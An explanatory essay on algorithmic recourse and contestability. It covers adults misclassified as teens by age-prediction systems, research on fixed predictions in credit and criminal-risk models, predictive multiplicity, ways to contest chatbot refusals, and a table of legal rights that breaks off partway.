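*Instagram's AI Thinks You're a Teen. How Do You Prove It Wrong?*, by Ruchica S, describes what adults lose when Instagram misclassifies them as teens. Instagram shows them less sensitive content, and only people they follow or are already connected with can message them, which could matter to someone who relies on messages from new customers. The mistake is more serious if Meta takes an adult for a child under 13, because it then deactivates the account and will delete it unless the user proves their age.

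Adults wrongly treated as minors have a less clear way to regain adult access than they do on ChatGPT. Users who try to change their birthday from under 18 to over 18 must show an identity document or let the company Yoti estimate their age from their face. But an adult whose listed birthday was already correct has nothing to change. Ruchica S advises such users to follow the notice in the app, if they received one, or report the problem through the service's support hub.

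Neither OpenAI's help page nor Meta's announcement says how often adults are misclassified as minors. Even a fairly accurate system could misclassify many of them. If a service has 100 million accounts, a tenth of which belong to minors, and it flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults, it will restrict 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults, so a third of the people it restricts will be adults. A higher error rate might be acceptable where mistakes are easy to correct, since the restrictions are mild and protecting children is a good reason for them. But an adult who has no accepted document, and whose face looks young to the software, may face a fixed prediction, meaning one that they can do nothing to change.

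Being stuck in one chatbot's teen version limits an adult's use of that chatbot but doesn't exclude them from a whole kind of good. The exclusion could become broader if many services relied on the same few verification companies, because a person who failed one check might then fail them all. Meta wants laws that would require app stores to verify age once and pass the result to every app. An error would then affect an adult in every app, though one successful correction could also fix it everywhere.

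## Recourse by changing one's circumstances

A rejected borrower who can qualify by paying off a debt has recourse. An adult who has no way to pass an age check has a fixed prediction, meaning one that nothing they can do would change. Researchers have built methods for finding what a person could change to get a better result from a model, and for proving that no change open to them would work.

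### The cheapest change that works

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, wrote recourse as an optimization problem. Let *x* be the list of facts, or features, that a model uses about a person, and let *f*(*x*) = 1 mean that the model gives the result the person wants. An action *a* is a list of changes to those features, and *A*(*x*) contains every action open to that person. The problem is then:

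minimize cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = 1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

If any allowed action works, the solution is the easiest one. If none does, the person has no recourse as long as the lender keeps using that model.

Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to five times their years in their current job, and approves anyone who reaches 60. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in the job for two years scores 50. A $10,000 raise would get them approved, and so would two more years in the job at the same pay. The cost function determines which of these changes counts as easier.

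Ustun and colleagues score the difficulty of a change by comparing the person with everyone else the model might judge. A score of 0.25 means that the person has to move at least one feature by 25 percentiles, such as from the median income to the 75th percentile. Their software can also list several ways to get a different decision. In data on 30,000 credit card customers, one rejected applicant would have been approved if their latest payment had been $790 instead of nothing, or if they had had a zero balance in four of the previous six months instead of one.

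Routine modeling choices can take recourse away without anyone noticing. When Ustun and colleagues tuned a model on the same data to use fewer features, its error rate barely changed. But some people lost recourse, and the median change required of those who still had it rose from 20 percentiles to 39. The cause was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. Recording only recent defaults would let people recover with time.

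### Nearby points that nobody can reach

Advice about recourse is usually a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the model to give another result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The ideal explanation changes the facts as little as possible. A company can produce these explanations without disclosing its model.

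A change that seems small numerically may be impossible for a person to make. Ustun and colleagues point out that the original method put no limits on which features could change, so its recommendations could include changing something immutable, such as age. Other impossible changes are harder to spot. Suppose a model rewards a long account history but marks people down once they turn 60. A 59-year-old who needs two more years of history cannot get them without turning 61, when the model would mark them down for age.

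A counterfactual explanation doesn't prove that a person has recourse, and failing to find one doesn't prove that they lack it if the method searched only combinations of features that appear in past customers' records.

The "closest" change also depends on how the method weighs different kinds of change against each other. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) explains that one lender's data might make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, while another's might make it equivalent to $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice without either asking which change that person finds easier.

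Explanations that focus on what is easiest to change can also hide the reason for a decision. If a model relies heavily on race, but slightly more income would change the result, the explanation may mention only income. Barocas and colleagues warn that applicants could then believe the outcome was under their control and miss grounds for contesting it.

### Why recourse matters to people who never use it

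Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argue that recourse is valuable because of what it guarantees, as well as for the decisions it reverses:

1. Some goods are "modally robust", which means that they bring benefits across a range of situations that might arise, and not only in the one that does.
2. Recourse is such a good, because it is a systematic way to reverse unfavorable decisions across many possible situations.
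3. Two parts of a good life, trust and the ability to pursue plans over time, depend on it.

Two people might each get a loan when only one of them could have planned around getting it. That person could have found out how to fix a rejection, while the other got the money because a clerk was in a generous mood.

This argument makes recourse valuable as a support for agency and trust rather than purely for its own sake. But it explains why someone could reasonably want recourse even if they never need it. It also sets a high standard, because a single tip that works only if nothing else changes is hardly robust.

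Sullivan and Verreault-Julien reach a similar standard in *From Explanation to Recommendation* through the capability approach, which judges arrangements by the real options they give people. According to Huang and Grote's summary in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), advice gives people real options only if they can act on it and it is varied enough to suit different circumstances.

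### How to prove that a prediction is fixed

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, developed a test of whether any change would work, whatever its cost. It has three steps:

1. List the limits on how features can change. Age can only rise, the number of accounts has to be a whole number, and nobody can be both married and single. Some limits connect features, so that two more years of account history also add two years to a person's age.
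2. Build the reachable set, which contains every combination of features that the person could attain within those limits. A solver finds the smallest allowed change, adds the result to the set, rules that change out and looks for the next one until none remain.
3. Ask the model for its prediction at every point in the set.

The answer is "yes" if the model gives the desired result at any reachable point. It is "no" if the set is complete and every point fails, which proves that the prediction is fixed. If the set is incomplete and no point in it works, the method abstains, because an untested point might succeed.

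The test needs only a model's outputs, so an auditor can reuse the same reachable sets for any model, including one whose inner workings are secret. The sets grow very quickly with the number of features. Kothari and colleagues keep the work manageable by handling features separately when they can change independently.

They recommend including only limits that apply to everybody. A finding that someone has no recourse is then hard to dispute, but a finding that they have it may not help them, since it could depend on a rise in income that they have no hope of getting. The test can therefore show that a model is harmful but not that it is safe.

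### The most accurate model can permanently deny people

Kothari and colleagues give an invented example with 150 people, in which a lender knows only whether each person has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both answers can change from no to yes, but never back.

| Applied before | 60 or older | Would repay | Would not repay | Most accurate decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
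| No | No | 25 | 10 | Approve | 10 |
| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Approve | 11 |
| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Approve | 12 |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Deny | 15 |

The most accurate classifier makes 48 errors, so it classifies 68% of people correctly. It denies all 42 people aged 60 or older who have applied before. They cannot reduce their age or undo a past application, so their reachable set contains only their current point. Their denials are therefore permanent, even for the 15 who would repay.

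Approving everyone makes 60 errors, for an accuracy of 60%. It is the most accurate rule that leaves nobody stuck. Any such rule has to approve the last group, because its members can't move to another one, and the lender makes fewer errors by approving the other three groups as well.

Approving the last group therefore adds 12 errors overall, because it adds 27 bad loans and 15 good ones. An accuracy score counts the 15 wrongful denials as errors and the other 27 denials as correct, but it doesn't reflect that all 42 are permanent. The 15 people wrongly denied also can't prove the model wrong, since a lender sees repayments only from people it has approved.

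This doesn't mean the lender should approve everyone. If 27 of 42 borrowers default, the lender loses money and the borrowers may end up worse off too. It might be better to collect another feature that people can change, such as savings. If that feature helped separate the 15 who would repay from the 27 who would default, accuracy and access could both improve. The example shows that accuracy and access can conflict, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

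### Fixed predictions in credit data

Kothari and colleagues also trained models on three public credit datasets and tested everyone the models rejected. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, while XGBoost and random forests combine many decision trees.

| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity credit | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
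| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The percentages are the shares of rejected people with fixed predictions. No type of model did best on every dataset. On the FICO data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, but the share of rejected people left without recourse was nine percentage points higher with the random forest. A lender choosing between the two could reduce permanent denials by using XGBoost, with almost no loss of accuracy.

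No lender was using these models, so the results don't show how many real borrowers lack recourse. They probably underestimate how many people would lack recourse under these models, since the test ignored personal obstacles.

Existing tools for generating advice often hid the problem. A tool called DiCE gave impossible advice to 42.1% of the people in the FICO data whom the XGBoost model rejected. It found no advice for another 42.7%, though about half of them did have recourse. Simple limits, such as requiring whole numbers, are not enough to prevent such mistakes. When the software from Ustun and colleagues enforced only simple limits, about 99% of the people whom the logistic regression model rejected seemed to have recourse, but only 77.8% actually did.

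### Groups with no way out

Checking only the people in a dataset for recourse can miss others who lack it and whom the model will judge later. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) instead search for groups in which every possible member has a fixed prediction. They divided the FICO data into 155 groups by traits that people can't change. For 37.4% of the groups, checking the training records suggested that everyone had recourse when some possible members did not.

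Their method needs the model but no personal records, so outsiders can use it on published scoring systems. They applied it to Pennsylvania's sentencing risk tool, which scores 37 features. Even when they let every part of a person's criminal history change, they found two groups, defined by age and sex, whose members could never score as low-risk.

In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) say the problem affects every male defendant under 21, whatever his record. Outside experts had periodically audited the tool without catching it.

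Cheon and colleagues also extended the reachable-set test to features such as exact income, which can take too many values to list. Their method draws reachable points at random. If at least 1% of all reachable points would give the desired result, the chance of 299 draws in a row failing is less than 5% (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). A run of 299 failures is therefore good evidence that recourse is rare or absent, but it doesn't prove that there is none.

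The researchers tested this on a model they had trained on records of 29,400 New York defendants. Of the people it predicted would be rearrested, 17.3% had fixed predictions, even if they could clear their arrest records and complete more programs. Nobody can erase past arrests at will, but the researchers assumed it to test whether a clean record could ever outweigh the model's other features. For these people, it almost never could. Age at release and a record of drug abuse contributed most to keeping their predictions fixed.

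### Features are not actions

The invented lender's advice to earn $10,000 more assumes everything else will stay the same. If the applicant takes a new job at $55,000, their years in the job drop to zero and their score is 55, so the lender rejects them again despite a $15,000 rise. If they instead stay in their current job for another year and get a $5,000 raise, they score 60 and get the loan. Barocas and colleagues use a similar case to show that people change their jobs and habits rather than isolated numbers in a model.

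Advice can also conflict with the rest of a person's life. Someone who wants to leave a job for better health insurance may not be willing to stay just to qualify for credit. A lender could try to avoid such advice by learning more about each applicant, but Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because respecting people's choices would then require invading their privacy.

One reply is to offer people several routes and let them choose. Another is to ask them beforehand which features they can change. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, favor asking beforehand, and cite user research suggesting that people can rank their preferences with little effort and are more satisfied when they do. Greater satisfaction doesn't show that more people eventually get the decision they want.

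Budde and colleagues then simulated what happens when advice is limited to what each person can change. They used artificial loan data with four features that people could in principle change, and randomly chose which of them each person could change in practice. They searched exhaustively for advice and counted only advice that led to a realistic profile.

| Features each person could change | Share with workable advice |
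|---|---|
| All 4 | 95.9% |
| 3 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 53.9% |
| 1 | 22.0% |

A faster method based on neural networks still found a change that flipped the decision for 83.6% of people who could alter only one feature, but the resulting profile was at least as typical as the original for just 25.8%. Real people's limits are not random, so these figures don't estimate how many borrowers have recourse, but they do show how easily general advice can overstate recourse.

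### Passing the test without becoming a better risk

Some changes alter a model's prediction without affecting the outcome it is meant to predict. In the German credit data, Ustun and colleagues' software produced an option that included getting a telephone. A phone might change the lending decision, but it is unlikely to make anyone much better at repaying a loan. If many applicants followed such advice, the lender would approve more people who later defaulted.

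*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* recommends only actions that should improve the real outcome, such as a borrower's chance of repaying. It also uses knowledge of causes to design decision systems that will accept people who have improved. This protects lenders and borrowers better than advice to buy a phone, but it requires knowing what causes repayment, which may not be clear from data about past borrowers.

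Requiring people to improve is also unfair to those the model has misjudged. The 15 people in Kothari and colleagues' example would already repay their loans. They need the lender to correct its decision, and asking them to become safer borrowers first would make them responsible for fixing the lender's mistake.

### When the advice expires

Recourse takes time, and the model may change in the meantime. Lenders routinely retrain their models as the economy or borrowers' behavior shifts. An applicant could spend a year following advice and then find that the new model requires something else.

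According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues propose that the law treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If the applicant makes the recommended changes, the lender has to approve the loan, whatever its model predicts by then. The lender then bears the risk of a recession or of having given bad advice. That seems reasonable for a limited period, since the lender can anticipate changes to its model much better than the applicant can. But a promise with no time limit could oblige the lender to make loans it knows will fail.

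People often carry out advice imprecisely, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of work by Pawelczyk and colleagues. The summary describes a method that favors advice likely to work despite such deviations. A margin of safety helps, but the person usually has to do more to meet it. If saving $1,000 is just enough, advice to save $1,200 is safer but harder to follow.

A promise is harder to keep when places are limited. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) points out that one person's recourse can affect the outcomes and advice that others get from the same provider. If 50 rejected applicants all earn the certificate that a college recommended, and it has ten places, at least 40 of them will have done the work and still be rejected. The college could tell applicants how many places it expects to have, but it can't honestly guarantee each of them a place.

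### Recourse costs some people more

Two groups can face equal error rates while one has to do far more to reverse a rejection. Ustun and colleagues trained two models on data about financial distress, one on everyone and one only on people aged 35 or over. They set both to approve 10% of people. For young adults, the median change needed for approval was 14 percentiles under the model trained on everyone and 66 under the other. In a German dataset, the change needed also differed between men and women with similar predicted risk and the same true outcome, although the model did not use gender.

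According to Budde and colleagues, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) trace such disparities to the effects of group membership on other features. For example, if discrimination holds down women's pay, many women will be further from the same target income. Budde and colleagues add that groups may also differ in what they can change.

Budde and colleagues tested this by assigning race at random in their artificial data, so that it had no effect on income or any other feature. Each person could change only two features, and which two depended strongly on race. Recourse was then harder for some races than for others, and an audit that assumed everyone could change the same features would have missed this. Because the researchers built the difference into the data, the result demonstrates a flaw in such audits but isn't evidence about real racial gaps.

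People who are told what they must change to be approved may still be unable to change it. Budde and colleagues quote Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's worry that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often while having the least time, money and social support to pursue it. Governments or other third parties could share the burden, a response Budde and colleagues credit to von Kügelgen and colleagues. That would cost public money, and some people might exaggerate their difficulties to get help. But leaving the whole burden on individuals can make discrimination look like a personal failure.

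### When a prediction should be hard to change

Content moderation reverses the usual goal of recourse, because a platform doesn't want a spammer to escape detection by posting less often or editing a profile. Kothari and colleagues therefore argue that fixed predictions are desirable there, and a platform can use the same test to check whether any changes within a bad actor's reach would let them through.

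Cheon and colleagues measured the trade-off by comparing four ways of choosing a model, using Twitter data on bots and human users. The table gives accuracy as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random bot as more bot-like than a random human. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| How they chose the model | Predictions open to gaming | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored gaming | 60.0% | 0.763 |
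| Used only features that users can't change | 0.0% | 0.570 |
| Checked for gaming with simplified constraints | 57.1% | 0.754 |
| Checked for gaming with the full constraints | 9.9% | 0.727 |

The simplified check was the most misleading because it flagged no predictions as open to gaming. The full check prevented most gaming with a modest loss of accuracy, so platforms may get most of the benefit without making every prediction fixed.

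The people harmed are those the model mistakes for bots. If they can't clear themselves by changing their behavior, they need someone to review the decision. Lenders who fear gaming have good reason to drop features that people can fake, but that fear doesn't justify ignoring real changes such as paying off debts.

### Taking the goal for granted

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that recourse usually takes a person's goal as given, such as a job, a loan or a college place. Huang and Grote give the example of telling a rejected job applicant that one more internship would have secured an interview. The applicant might spend months on the internship without asking whether the career is worth pursuing. Ji thinks AI systems should protect people's ability to form and revise their goals, especially that of disadvantaged people, whom a wrong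 choice would hurt most.

This objection is weak when someone needs a loan to repair the car they drive to work. It is stronger for education and careers, where a system's advice can shape what people come to want. Even there, withholding the advice wouldn't help, because applicants can decide more sensibly whether to give up on a career if they know what getting into it would take. An honest adviser would also tell them that the internship may not be enough.

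## Contesting a decision as wrong

A person who contests a decision argues that it was a mistake and should be reversed, whereas a person who seeks recourse accepts the decision, at least for practical purposes, and hopes for a better one next time.

Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative, because the person trusts the company's advice and follows it, and contestation as adversarial, because the person is looking for an error that the company may prefer to keep hidden. Overturning a decision takes stronger evidence than starting a review. Huang and Grote call a decision contestable if people can get the evidence needed to start a review.

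### What counterfactual explanations can support

Counterfactual explanations, the usual source of advice about recourse, can sometimes also help people contest a decision. Suppose an applicant learns that the employer would have interviewed them if they had been white, with everything else unchanged. That is a good reason to demand a review, even if an extra year of experience would also have secured the interview.

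A company is unlikely to volunteer that explanation, and searching for it can take a lot of work. Being white or being a man might not have changed the result on its own, even though being a white man would have. Five such attributes make 31 combinations to check.

Even the right explanation may prove only part of the case that a decision was wrong. If Kyle Behm had learned that a better personality test score would have got him an interview, he would still have had to show that his mental health condition lowered his score and did not affect how well he could do the job.

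Counterfactual explanations can also reveal that a generally accurate model has misjudged an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often lack iron. He argues that the pattern does not apply to him because he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Thalassemia can itself cause anemia and tiredness, which weakens his argument but rather supports Huang and Grote's point that such arguments need expert knowledge.

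These explanations are a poor way to find mistakes in a person's records. If a bank rejects a mortgage application because it recorded the applicant's debts wrongly, an explanation about her income won't reveal the error, but showing her the file would.

### Three standards for the same decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, compare the decision a lender makes with two decisions it should have made by its own standards:

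- The **normatively correct** decision depends on what the applicant would really do. A lender that wants to lend to people who repay should approve everyone who would repay and nobody else.
- The **epistemically correct** decision depends on the true probability of repayment, *p*(*x*), among people with the applicant's features *x*. The lender should approve the applicant if *p*(*x*) is above its threshold, τ.
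- The **actual** decision depends on the model's estimate of that probability and on the features in the lender's file, either of which may be wrong.

"Normatively" refers here to the lender's own aim, which may or may not be just.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 70%. Its model estimates that Nadia, an applicant, has a 65% chance, so the lender rejects her. If she would have repaid, the rejection was normatively incorrect. It was also epistemically incorrect if 74% of people with her features would repay, because she would then have met the lender's own threshold. If only 66% would, the rejection was epistemically correct, even though Nadia would have repaid.

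Freiesleben and colleagues use these standards to rank what a person might be able to show, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudged what this person would do | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudged what this person's features justify | Incorrect feature values; predictive multiplicity |
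| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision for this person or someone similar | Some conflicts between an explanation and common sense |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for this person or someone similar | Weaker conflicts of the same kind |

### Why explanations reveal errors only "somewhere"

Common explanation methods reach only the two weakest levels. Their results can clash with common sense, for instance by showing that a model treats two nearly identical people differently, but they don't show which of the two decisions is wrong.

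In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying. The lender means to approve everyone above 0.5, but its faulty model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. The model rejects an applicant with a score of 0.20, who then learns that it would have approved a score of 0.26. Two such similar people should have received the same decision, so the model has made a mistake. Both scores are below 0.5, so the mistake is the approval at 0.26, and the applicant's rejection was correct.

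Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar conflict in the German credit data. A model rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME, a second method that approximates a model's behavior near one person with a simple weighted sum, also indicated that asking for more helped. This makes little sense, but the mistake could be approving the larger loan rather than rejecting the smaller one. The model was an overgrown decision tree that got 68% of its test cases right, when approving everyone would have scored about 70%. A strange explanation can therefore be a sign of a bad model, but it doesn't show whether the decision about any one applicant was wrong.

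By contrast, if changing only an applicant's race changes the decision, that is evidence of racial discrimination, and the applicant has grounds to contest the decision even if the employer's prediction about them was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside, so their argument doesn't conflict with Huang and Grote's.

### One loan and three grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. In Nadia's case they might look like this:

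| Ground | What Nadia would show | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect feature values | Her file lists a debt she has repaid, and without it the model's estimate is 0.74 | Nadia has the receipt; the lender has the file and the model |
| Neglected overruling evidence | She has paid her rent on time for ten years, which the model does not consider | Nadia has the rent records, but nobody has a model that includes them |
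| Predictive multiplicity | Of 100 equally well-supported models, 40 would approve her | The lender, which would have to train the other models |

**Incorrect feature values** are the simplest ground for contesting a decision. Nadia needs to see her file, prove the mistake and have the lender run the model again. Her argument assumes that the model is sound, which the lender can hardly deny while relying on it. But if the corrected estimate were only 0.68, the rejection would still stand even though the lender had made a mistake about her.

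A challenge based on **overruling evidence** requires judgment, because a reviewer has to decide whether ten years of rent payments raise Nadia's chance of repaying from 0.65 to above 0.7. Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground for contesting a decision by proving that, for an ideal predictor, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

The proof works for a threshold of 0.5 but not for the 0.7 that Nadia's lender uses. If 100 applicants each have a 75% chance of repaying, the lender approves them all, and 25 default. If new evidence then shows that 50 of them have a 90% chance and the other 50 a 60% chance, the lender approves only the first 50. This produces 5 defaults and 30 wrongful rejections, so the number of mistakes rises from 25 to 35. The lender's expected cost falls, however, because a lender with a threshold of 0.7 counts a default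 as more than twice as bad as a wrongful rejection. The conclusion still holds for someone in Nadia's position. If her rent record does put her chance of repaying above 0.7, approving her is more likely to be right than rejecting her.

**Predictive multiplicity** means that equally well-supported models give different predictions for the same person. It arises because developers make many choices that the data don't settle, some of them as arbitrary as the random numbers that start the training. Freiesleben and colleagues use it to calculate a minimum chance of error:

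1. If approving Nadia is epistemically correct, the 60 models that reject her are wrong.
2. If rejecting her is correct, the 40 models that approve her are wrong.
3. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

The chance of at least 40% applies to a model picked at random before anyone has seen its decision. It doesn't mean that Nadia's rejection has at least a 40% chance of being wrong, because the lender's model has already rejected her. If rejecting her is correct, that model is one of the 60 that got it right.

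The figure also doesn't show whether most of the models agree with the lender's. It would be 10% whether 90 of the 100 models approved Nadia or 90 rejected her, but her complaint would be much stronger if 90 approved her. The lender should therefore tell her how the models split. A split of 40 to 60 suggests that an arbitrary choice of model decided her application, which is a fair complaint but doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

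### Is every borderline decision contestable?

If a decision could be contested whenever one similarly accurate model gave a different result, a great many decisions would be open to challenge. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) examined data on defendants scored by COMPAS. It compared more than two million simple decision trees of similar accuracy. In 52% of the cases, at least one tree gave a different prediction from the others. With only 500 models, the figure was 48%.

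Adding models can only increase that share, so one model out of two million giving a different decision means very little. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a conflict ratio, the share of models that give a person the less common decision. Nadia's is 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much less disagreement. They built 78 models from records of people released from prison in Catalonia, where officials have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the people in the test set, and two randomly chosen models agreed 91% of the time. The models disagreed mostly about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo had required every model to lower its risk score when a prisoner made progress in rehabilitation, and to have similar error rates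 across groups. They suggest these requirements may have helped the models agree.

The amount of disagreement also depends on how an evaluator builds the set of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues simulated data in which half the cases were toss-ups. Models trained on the same sample agreed about many of these cases, while 200 models trained on random resamples revealed most of the disagreement. A lender that wanted to avoid challenges could vary its models too little or count too few of them as equally good, while an applicant's lawyer could argue for counting too many. Singh and Castillo accepted models within one percentage point of the best, whereas Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted a gap of ten points in an experiment on employment data. A model that is ten points less accurate isn't obviously as well supported as the best one.

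So multiplicity often makes a decision contestable when the person is close to the threshold, but not always. Singh and Castillo would resolve these cases in the prisoner's favor by always using the lowest risk score from any of the models. They call this a "built-in appeal", because prisoners benefit without having to find the other models or argue about them. Compared with a single scoring model, the policy cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. In a test set of 1,881 people, that is roughly 200 fewer wrongful flags and 77 more missed reoffenders.

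Giving people the benefit of the doubt makes sense when the decision is a punishment, but less so for loans, where approving everyone whom at least one model approves would leave more borrowers with debts they can't repay. This approach also makes the result depend on how many models are in the set, because adding one can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it.

Another option is to send disputed cases to a human reviewer, as both Frohnapfel and colleagues and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) recommend. It is uncertain whether this makes decisions less arbitrary. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier research has generally not tested whether differences between models affect the people who make the final decisions.

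Arbitrariness may not be wrong in every case. Creel and Hellman argue that the problem is being shut out of a whole market. If they are right, Nadia has a weak complaint when other lenders use different models and a strong one when they all use the same model.

Nadia's complaint would also be stronger if arbitrary decisions fell mainly on one group. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites Watson-Daniels and colleagues, who found that disagreement between models disproportionately affects people from minority groups. The paper proposes ways to reduce this disagreement, which would make decisions more consistent. But the models could still all give the same wrong answer, and she would have lost her evidence that the decision was in doubt.

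### Rejecting the decision-maker's standard

None of the three grounds helps someone who disagrees with the rule itself. Nadia might accept that her chance of repaying is 0.65 but argue that a threshold of 0.7 is too strict, because it excludes people like her, about two-thirds of whom would repay. A student accused of using AI in an exam might admit it but argue that schools should allow it. Freiesleben and colleagues recognize such objections but set them aside, along with the complaint that a prediction is accurate only because it reflects past discrimination.

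This limit is reasonable for a procedure that reviews one case at a time. A reviewer who lowered the threshold for Nadia alone would be unfair to everyone else with the same score, so a regulator or legislature is a better place to argue about the threshold. But if a review only checks whether a company followed its own rules, the company shouldn't present it as an answer to people who say the rules are unjust.

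The account also relies on decision-makers wanting to correct their mistakes. A lender loses money when it turns away a good borrower, though perhaps less than a careful review would cost. An employer with 50 excellent applicants for one job loses almost nothing by wrongly rejecting one of them.

### Rerunning a decision with changed inputs

People can't contest a decision effectively if the company controls all the evidence. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes that anyone who receives an adverse decision should be able to change the inputs and see what the system would have decided. They would have 30 days to request access and could make up to 50 queries to the version of the model that made the decision. Huang and Grote also favor a limited number of queries chosen by the person, and Freiesleben and colleagues want similar access so that people can check the effect of wrong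 information.

In Stewart's main example, an employer's software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Because this changes the outcome, she would be entitled to an appeal, in which the employer would have to justify the difference. A shift of more than 15 percentile points would also entitle her to an appeal, even if it didn't change the outcome.

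Some of these differences are fair. Maria's score also rises to 0.69 when she replaces older programming tools on her résumé with newer ones, and an employer may have good reason to prefer the newer skills. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should be irrelevant, and leaves the decision to whoever hears the appeal.

Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, people who had obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people without it won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this difference probably doesn't show what access would achieve for others, because lawyers avoid cases they can't prove and people may drop a case when the evidence turns out to be weak. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system,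 so the measure of access partly reflects how good the case was. The better argument for the proposal is that people should be able to check a claim made about them.

The main objection is that applicants could learn to game the system. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to reconstruct a complicated model. That argument is weaker for simple models, which are common in high-stakes decisions. RisCanvi uses logistic regression with 43 features, so if it returned exact scores, 44 well-chosen queries could in principle reveal every weight. A system could return rough bands instead, but Maria would then have weaker evidence. For fraud detection, where gaming is a bigger danger, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests.

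Queries can also expose private information about the people whose records trained the model. Huang and Grote note that technical protections against this work only if the number of queries is limited, but the fewer queries a person can make, the less likely they are to find the evidence they need.

Companies could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the one they use. Stewart suggests unannounced audits and penalties like those for cheating on vehicle emissions tests.

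Few people will know which inputs to change. Stewart proposes that the system run standard tests for characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, which would take 10 to 15 queries. Huang and Grote propose providing case workers, who could have told Behm that his diagnosis might be relevant to his test score. Case workers cost money, but without them the right would mainly help people who already understand how such systems work.

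### Contesting a chatbot's refusal

Someone refused by a chatbot is in almost the opposite position to Maria. They can already resend the request with a different biography or in another dialect, as often as their plan allows. But they usually have no decision to appeal, because the refusal is just a message in a conversation.

Stewart lists five ways that contesting a decision can fail: people don't know the reason for it, can't get evidence, have nowhere to take a complaint, face a reviewer with no clear standards, or win and see nothing corrected. Chatbot users can gather some evidence themselves, so the last three problems are probably more serious for them. Their evidence is imperfect, because a model may answer on the second attempt by chance, and users may not know what the system has stored about them or whether the company has since changed the model.

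The three grounds for reversal still apply, with some changes. A false detail in the chatbot's memory, such as the wrong age, is an incorrect feature value. A nurse who explains why she needs to know about a dangerous dose offers overruling evidence, though the chatbot usually can't verify it. If the same model answers a request six times out of ten, the refusals look arbitrary, much as Nadia's rejection did.

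After a single refusal, rewording the request is quicker than any formal challenge, and reviewing every refused message would be very expensive. Formal challenges are more useful for refusals that keep happening. To make them possible, a company would need to let users save a refusal together with the model version and any stored information that affected it. Users should decide whether to save it, because a record of refused questions about health, sex or religion could do more harm than the refusals. A successful challenge should correct the user's stored profile or change how the model handles that kind of request, because the user may no longer need an answer to the original question.

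## Legal rights to notice, explanation and review

Whether a company must explain a decision or look at it again depends on where the person lives, what the decision was about and how much of it a computer made. These are the main rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom:

| Law | When it applies | What the person can get | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | A fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | An explanation, human review and a chance to contest the decision | Data protection authorities and courts |
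| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | An organization bases a decision with such effects on a listed high-risk AI system | An explanation | National market surveillance authorities |
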